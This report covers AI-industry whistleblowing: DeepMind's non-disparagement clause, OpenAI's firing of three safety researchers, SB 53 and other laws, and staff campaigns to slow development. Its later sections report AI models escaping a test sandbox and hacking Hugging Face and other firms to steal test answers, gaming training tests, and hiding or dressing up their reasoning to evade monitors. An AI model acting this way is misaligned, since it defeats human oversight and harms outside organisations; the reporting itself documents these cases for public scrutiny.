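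Liguori's interview led DeepMind's current British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two of them spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. One doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared it would still silence colleagues. If it was unenforceable, the employee thought, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

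#### A weaker threat than OpenAI's

Google's clause did not put people's savings at risk as OpenAI's did, because Alphabet's shares are publicly traded and a former employee can sell vested stock without the company's help. The main dangers were a lawsuit and damage to a career. British law voids a contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but plenty of criticism is not protected, and few engineers could say exactly what the law covers.

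Breaking a clause can lead to an expensive lawsuit even if a court would refuse to enforce it. If a former employee sees a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost £150,000 to defend, the expected cost of speaking is £3,000. That would not stop someone as determined as Liguori, but it might well stop a colleague with a milder objection. Google had its own reason not to sue, since a case against a researcher who had criticised military AI would have drawn far more attention to the criticism.

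TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes non-compete agreements that kept some DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Google defended the agreements as standard. These terms make a threat to join a rival less believable, though they don't restrict criticism.

#### What Google changed

On 30 October, nine days after the BBC interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires to remove the part of the clause that applied after they left. Existing contracts did not change, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that current staff wanted Google to remove the clause from them too. By 1 December, according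 to Steinhorn, the company was considering amending existing contracts retroactively, but it had not announced any such change.

| | Bound while employed? | Bound after leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Yes | No |
| Staff on existing contracts | Yes | On paper, but Google has said it will not enforce the clause |

An internal assurance is useful, but it leaves people relying on the company's goodwill. A later executive might take a different view, and a former employee might need a lawyer to hold Google to its word. Rewriting the contracts would remove that doubt with little downside for Google, so the delay is rather hard to defend unless it is only a matter of paperwork.

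Publicity seems to have achieved what Kirsch's formal disclosure had not. However, the word "recently" means Google could have changed new hires' employment contracts before the story broke. The assurance to former staff is better evidence of influence, because the executive gave it in response to the internal discussion. As at OpenAI, the company could concede without giving up any business, and Google kept its military contracts when it withdrew a restriction on people who criticised them.

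### What confidentiality still covers

The engineer who found the poison instructions would now be better off at all three companies. After leaving, they could probably say that the launch was reckless and that they had lost confidence in the company's leaders. They still could not publish the test results, the internal report or executives' messages about it, except where the law protects the disclosure.

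Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a researcher finds a way to cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10 percent, a rival that learns of it could save $100 million without paying for the research. A former employee who described how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could help someone steal them. Some safety findings are also dangerous to disclose, since the prompts that produced the poison instructions would be as useful to a poisoner as to a regulator.

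These arguments justify keeping particular facts secret but not banning criticism, because an engineer can call a launch reckless without revealing a method, a password or a prompt. The better argument for non-disparagement clauses is that they help settle disputes. A company and a departing manager who have accused each other of misconduct may both prefer to stop arguing, and the company may pay for the manager's agreement. OpenAI offered no such bargain in its standard papers, since people got back only what they had already earned.

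Confidentiality terms could also be narrower than they usually are. A company could keep a safety test's prompts secret but let former staff reveal that a model had failed the test and that executives had launched it anyway. Executives might object that rivals would learn a good deal about the company's models from a series of such statements, and that people who hear about one failed test can be misled if they don't know how the others went. Both objections have some merit, but they apply much less to facts about process, such as how many days the testers had.

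Without such an exception, former staff can state their conclusions but not their evidence, and a company can dismiss them as disgruntled or out of date. With the independent body that the "Right to Warn" signers requested, the engineer could show the results of all 20 test runs to experts who had promised to keep them secret. The experts could then tell the public whether the concern was justified without publishing the prompts.

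## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers and the law on whistleblowing

The independent experts that the "Right to Warn" signers wanted could help only if employees could talk to them without losing their jobs. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after investigating a suspected leak. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

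### What the three researchers were working on

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Its roughly forty authors included Wang and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs for AI systems that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal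 chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine some of its records. Korbak was the main technical contact for the inquiry, and Balesni also worked on it. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR hired Greenblatt, who was also involved in the argument over model design, to help analyse the logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted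 messaging app.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". The Next Web (2026) had already reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

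OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

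| | What the researcher says OpenAI told them | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are good security practice | The same |
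| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

Both sides agree that an investigation into the handling of information came before the dismissals, that Korbak had written to Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. OpenAI also accepts that the three had raised safety concerns, and praised their "willingness to speak up". The two sides disagree about whether the three broke clear rules and whether their views on safety contributed to the decision to dismiss them.

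OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not publicly described the violations, and the researchers say they received no written explanation.

The comment about Wang's email access is hard to interpret. If the access was not the problem, OpenAI may have objected to something she did with what she read, which she denies, or she may have misunderstood the reason she was given. The reason may also have been a pretext, as Balesni alleges. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

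The timing fits both accounts. A company that finds details of its newest model in the press will look for the source, and staff in regular contact with an outside expert on the subject are obvious people to question. But employees who argue for more outside scrutiny are also the most likely to have such contacts, so a leak inquiry can fall mainly on critics even if nobody intends it to. The best evidence would be OpenAI's records of how it treated other staff who broke the same rules. If a product engineer had used disappearing messages with a friend at a supplier and received only a warning, the researchers' account would become much more plausible.

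Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If tired investigators made an honest mistake, the dismissals would be unfair but not retaliatory.

### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's answer

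On 8 October the three published a letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

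OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed their note, which cites "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed that monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. An internal memo said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

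This agreement is weak evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI, because Sam Altman had already promised wider access for outside evaluators on 12 September, before the dismissals. It is also weak evidence about why OpenAI fired the researchers. A company can share its employees' aims but object to how they pursue them, or it can endorse those aims to calm a public dispute.

Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR. It had not done so by then, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

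On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. As members of the minority party, they have little power to compel an answer.

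The letter also cited a warning, first reported by The New York Times, that two employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face hack. They said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. As with GPT-4o in 2024, staff had used the proper channel, but the schedule took priority.

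### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. He had led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, overseen them for 12 model releases and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

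Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its general method of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He thought AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices "when we aren't looking", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

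There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, since some faults appear only when millions of people use a product. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model's responses too flattering, although some testers had sensed the problem beforehand. The method works badly when a single failure would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Robinson and OpenAI, his former employer, mainly disagree about whether AI models can now cause such failures. OpenAI replied that it was expanding outside evaluation and real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

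Robinson knew the company's safety process unusually well, but the incidents he cited were already public. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone. Under the exit terms that OpenAI abandoned in 2024, he could have lost his vested equity for publishing such an essay. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, so his resignation was more an appeal to the public and lawmakers than an attempt to bargain with OpenAI.

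### What California's SB 53 protects

California has the most extensive AI-specific whistleblower rules of any American state. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

#### Who may report, and about what

SB 53 gives staff two levels of protection, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. All employees whose contracts are under California law are protected when they report a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model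 deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

A tester who studies whether agents can break out of their test environment would clearly qualify, but a billing engineer who happens to see the same logs probably would not. Many people fall between these two cases and may not know whether they qualify until a court decides.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

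Most of the disputes in earlier cases fall outside this definition. A chatbot that encourages delusions may harm hundreds of people, but in separate conversations rather than in one incident. The definition does not list erotica for adults. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover an engineer's objection to a legal Pentagon contract.

The protection for reporting violations is useful because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so any employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation. If a company's framework promises two weeks of testing for dangerous cyber abilities and a manager allows four days, a product engineer who tells the attorney general is protected without having to show that anyone could have died. But the company writes its own framework and can replace the two-week promise with something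 vaguer before the next launch.

#### The internal channel

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information points to a catastrophic danger or a violation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give officers and directors a summary at least quarterly. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report does not receive the summary.

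OpenAI and Anthropic had anonymous channels before the law required them. The law's main benefit is the quarterly summary, because a manager can no longer keep a concern from the board by failing to pass it on. But the summary is too slow for many release decisions. If a tester files a warning in early April and the model launches in May, directors might not read about the warning until late June.

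Anonymity also depends on how many people knew the facts. If only four people saw a test result, a manager who reads about it in an anonymous report has a one-in-four chance of guessing the author, and a better chance if one of the four complained at a meeting. A tester can leave out details to avoid being identified, but that makes the report harder to investigate.

#### What happens if a company retaliates

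A covered employee who sues must show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet this demanding standard, an employer would have to produce in court the details it had kept from the public.

Under SB 53, the employee can ask for an injunction and, after winning, for attorney's fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks a proper set of remedies, a limitation period, and a broad definition of who counts as an employee. A researcher who could lose $1 million in unvested stock by speaking out would want to know beforehand whether a court could restore it.

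### Three disclosures under SB 53

Suppose a tester at a large California developer runs a new agent 50 times, and in four runs it escapes the test environment and starts attacking hospital computers. The company plans to launch the agent on Monday, and the tester, whose job is to assess this kind of risk, reasonably believes that a similar escape after launch could kill more than 50 people.

The tester could show the logs to a manager, write to California's attorney general, or send the logs to an evaluator at an outside non-profit. The table compares the result of each choice for the tester and for a product engineer who found the same logs.

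| What the person reports | To a manager | To the attorney general or a federal authority | To an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports the danger | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The product engineer reports the danger | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Either reports that the company violated SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

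The version of the law on FindLaw applies to reports that a covered employee makes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator is none of these, even if the company brought the evaluator in. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but they would still work for METR, so telling them about a danger would probably not count as telling a covered employee.

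Balesni's conversations with an executive and a board member might qualify under SB 53 as reports to people with authority, if he was a covered employee and the danger was specific enough. A general worry that future designs will be harder to monitor may not be specific enough. Messages to Greenblatt or METR would not qualify. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he talked to METR. If that was the reason, SB 53 probably gives him no claim. He believes the real reason was the concerns he had raised inside the company, in which case he may have one.

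The restriction has some logic, because a government office has legal duties to protect secrets and its officials can investigate or sue, while an outside evaluator may have no authority over the company and may also work with its rivals. But METR's staff might be able to judge the logs by Monday, which the attorney general's staff are unlikely to manage. A law could protect disclosures to evaluators who meet set standards of secrecy and independence, without protecting disclosures to everyone.

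### Dangers that break no law

Outside SB 53, American protection is patchy, and no general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal rules protect private-sector workers mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. An engineer in Texas who thinks a legal product could cause a disaster may therefore not be protected if they tell the government.

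It is fairly easy to check whether somebody reported a breach of a statute, but a law that protects warnings of "danger" is harder to write, because danger is partly a matter of judgement and almost any AI model could be dangerous in some circumstances. If the law protected every warning, an employer might find it hard to dismiss an incompetent worker who had once sent an alarming email. The usual solution is to require a reasonable belief in a serious and specific danger. "This model escaped in four of 50 runs and we launch on Monday" would meet that test, but "AI might destroy civilisation" would not.

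#### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* takes this approach. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress in 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so if the tester's agent could plausibly harm 20 people instead of 50, a report could still qualify despite falling short of SB 53's threshold for danger.

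The bill would also cover former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a superior. The bill does not mention outside evaluators or journalists, so it would not solve Korbak's problem.

Its remedies are much stronger than California's. A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. An engineer on a salary of $400,000 who spent nine months out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay instead of $300,000. Employers could not require staff to waive these rights or to take the dispute to private arbitration first.

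The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme. A reward might persuade someone with a lot of unvested stock to come forward. It could also encourage weak claims, and it is unclear where the money would come from if the company had broken no law and paid no fine.

The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill also stalled in July, when a Senate vote to begin debating it failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, over matters unrelated to AI (MeriTalk's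 *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

#### Protection in Europe

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act applies the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can report to their employer or directly to a public authority. If neither acts by the deadline, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public, they can go to the press. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other good reasons for its actions.

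A report still has to concern a breach, or conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Reports of serious risks can meet this condition because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. A company that knows its agent escapes in four of 50 runs and does nothing has probably broken that duty, so the tester's report of the danger would also concern a breach.

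The directive mainly helps people who work in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco would generally have to rely on American law for protection against dismissal, even if their company sold the model in the EU. The directive doesn't cover DeepMind's London staff either, but British law already protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, provided that the disclosure is in the public interest and goes to a suitable recipient. Britain has had that rule since the 1990s, which suggests that it is workable to protect people who warn about dangers that break no law.

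None of these laws obliges a company to delay a launch because an employee objects. The two people who warned OpenAI about poor monitoring needed an executive who would accept a later shipping date more than they needed a lawyer. Legal protection makes it less risky to speak up and can bring a regulator into the dispute, but it does not make the warning more persuasive to someone who has already heard it.

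### How an unexplained dismissal affects those who remain

Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but the fear is easy to understand, and staff could feel it even if they didn't think OpenAI was lying.

Suppose a researcher is 80 percent sure that the three broke rules she would never break. If she is wrong about that, she thinks that being frank with outside auditors carries a 25 percent risk of dismissal. Her overall risk is

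0.2 × 0.25 = 5 percent

For an employee with $1 million in unvested stock, being frank with the auditors has an expected cost of $50,000. This gives her a good reason to tell them less, even though she mostly believes her employer. If a credible explanation made her 98 percent sure her employer was telling the truth, the expected cost would fall to $5,000.

She may also be unsure what is allowed. OpenAI's leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff cannot tell whether using an unapproved messaging app is such a mistake or part of a firing offence. People who don't know which conversations are dangerous tend to avoid all of them, including the ones the company wants them to have. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearer. Staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, one of which is model architectures, the subject of the leak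 at OpenAI. Korbak has asked companies for such rules.

OpenAI may nevertheless have good reasons for saying little. If the three did reveal something about Astra's design, a full account of the breach could confirm the secret to competitors. Describing how investigators traced a leak would help the next leaker avoid detection. Publishing details of private messages could harm the researchers or others named in them, and a false or careless accusation could lead to a defamation suit. Companies usually keep the reasons for dismissals private, and most employees would probably want them to.

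These reasons for withholding details are much weaker when applied to the dismissed researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns. A private letter would not have told competitors anything, and the researchers would already know what was in their own messages. A lawyer might still advise against it, because the researchers could use a written statement in a lawsuit. Not writing protects the company's legal position but reduces its staff's confidence, which OpenAI needs if its auditors are to hear about problems.

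OpenAI could instead give the evidence to someone independent, such as a retired judge. The reviewer would read the messages, interview both sides and compare the case with the company's handling of similar breaches. The reviewer could then announce whether the three had broken a clear rule and whether others had kept their jobs after doing the same, without revealing what the messages said. The Safety and Security Committee could commission this review, but staff might trust the committee's own verdict less, because most of the Foundation's directors have also sat on the board of the company that fired the three researchers.

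## Staff calls to slow AI development in 2026

Whistleblower laws are of little use to employees who think the whole industry is moving too fast, because the industry's pace is neither a violation nor a specific danger. In 2026 many people at the leading AI companies raised this worry, some with their executives and others in public. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed some training that year, though only for weeks at a time. How much their staff contributed to these decisions is hard to establish, because serious security incidents happened in the same months and many company leaders shared the staff's concerns.

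### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to measure their hacking skills. They found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers.

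Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said the incident was the first breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also deactivated the prototype.

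Other developers soon found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta disclosed a hack in August and Google disclosed three in September.

These incidents changed the requests that worried staff could usefully make. Refusing to release the prototype would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already keeping the model internal. To prevent a repeat, staff had to influence how the company trained and tested its models, or whether it trained them at all.

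### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These might include ways for inspectors to check what a company is training in its data centres.

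The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of them "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August it had 1,324, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

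Many of the signers were executives, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

An appeal to the government puts no pressure on a chief executive who signs it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted an estimate from LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's share was about twice the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter in 2018, but Anthropic's signers were agreeing with their managers, while the Maven signers were opposing theirs. Nearly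 a quarter of the first 1,134 signers (267) stayed anonymous, so some still saw reason for caution despite endorsement from the top.

The organisers had to choose between a strong demand and a long list of names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling", for example by referring to "emerging risks" without mentioning that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was right, because it let people sign whether or not they already wanted to slow down. In Granovetter's terms, a mild request lowers everyone's threshold for joining. It is also easy for executives to grant, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would support a demand that is hard to grant.

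### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who signed on the first day, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned publicly on 7 or 8 September (reports differ), accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible.

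Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two current Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making AI that is far more capable than people act as people intend). Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

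Coxon's message was familiar to his colleagues, one of whom wrote in a private chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described organising through office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Six people said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

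#### Leaving or staying

Coxon urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

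Someone who resigns stops contributing to work they consider dangerous and gives up money, which makes their warning believable. Coxon's post also reached people the July letter had not. The singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers shared it, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Its hosts thought the post arrived when a public already angry about data centres was beginning to worry about AI safety too.

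An employee who stays can still see test results, argue with executives and refuse particular work. Hirschman feared that departures would weaken this pressure, but in the short term Coxon's departure encouraged others to speak. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind made public statements that week, as Hubinger and Marks had done. A tenth resignation would probably attract far less attention than the first, while depriving the remaining staff of an equally valuable ally. The argument for leaving therefore weakens as more people leave, unless they leave together.

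People can also use their leverage before they join a company. Amodei wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says this almost always makes the other companies more interested in the practice, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If so, a group such as the Coalition could deliberately apply similar pressure, for example by having 50 sought-after researchers announce that they would only join companies that let outside evaluators inspect their training runs. The Coalition has not announced any such plan.

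### Donations against OpenAI's president

Some OpenAI employees had already turned to electoral politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, supports Leading the Future, a political network that says it favours federal AI rules but opposes policies it thinks would stifle innovation. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given it $12.5 million by the end of June, half of what they had promised. In May staff questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the network. OpenAI later said that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that the company did not control the network.

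In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000. He said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

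The employees gave $215,000, less than 1 percent of the $25 million that the Brockmans gave, and more than nine-tenths of the employees' total came from one person. Their job titles may matter more than their money, since a legislator who hears from Brockman, their president, that strict rules would be harmful now knows that some of OpenAI's own safety researchers disagree.

An early contest suggests that money has limits for both sides. Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress with more than $19 million in support from groups that favour safeguards. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and he narrowly lost. Cerón Uribe had given another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores.

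Staff usually try to influence executives by persuading them. These employees instead donated to help elect people who could pass laws that Brockman would have to obey. This could work even if OpenAI's leaders never agreed with them, but it takes years and depends on voters who care about many other things.

### From promises to a delay

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. On 12 September Amodei published an essay saying "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly supported it.

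OpenAI had meanwhile resumed its most ambitious work. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had given details of a two-week training pause and new security controls. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. OpenAI reported in November that it had again paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision KTVU attributed to safety concerns raised by OpenAI researchers.

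On 24 November Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the staff's two main concerns. The first was that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, which can teach a capable model to cheat. The second was that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning, and some wrote explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them.

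Some of these insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher expected AI systems smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Staff also discussed keeping future models for internal use, but Anthropic replied that this "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports that reply. The report does not show how many employees hold each view, because its sources were not a random sample of either company.

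Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

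### What staff caused

Staff pressure, the security incidents, and the leaders' own views or interests could each explain these decisions. The order of events rules out some versions of each explanation.

| What the company did | What staff had done by then | What else had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in July | Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring | OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face |
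| Anthropic announced a temporary slowdown by 2 September | More than 1,300 people had signed the letter | Anthropic had found that Claude had hacked three organisations |
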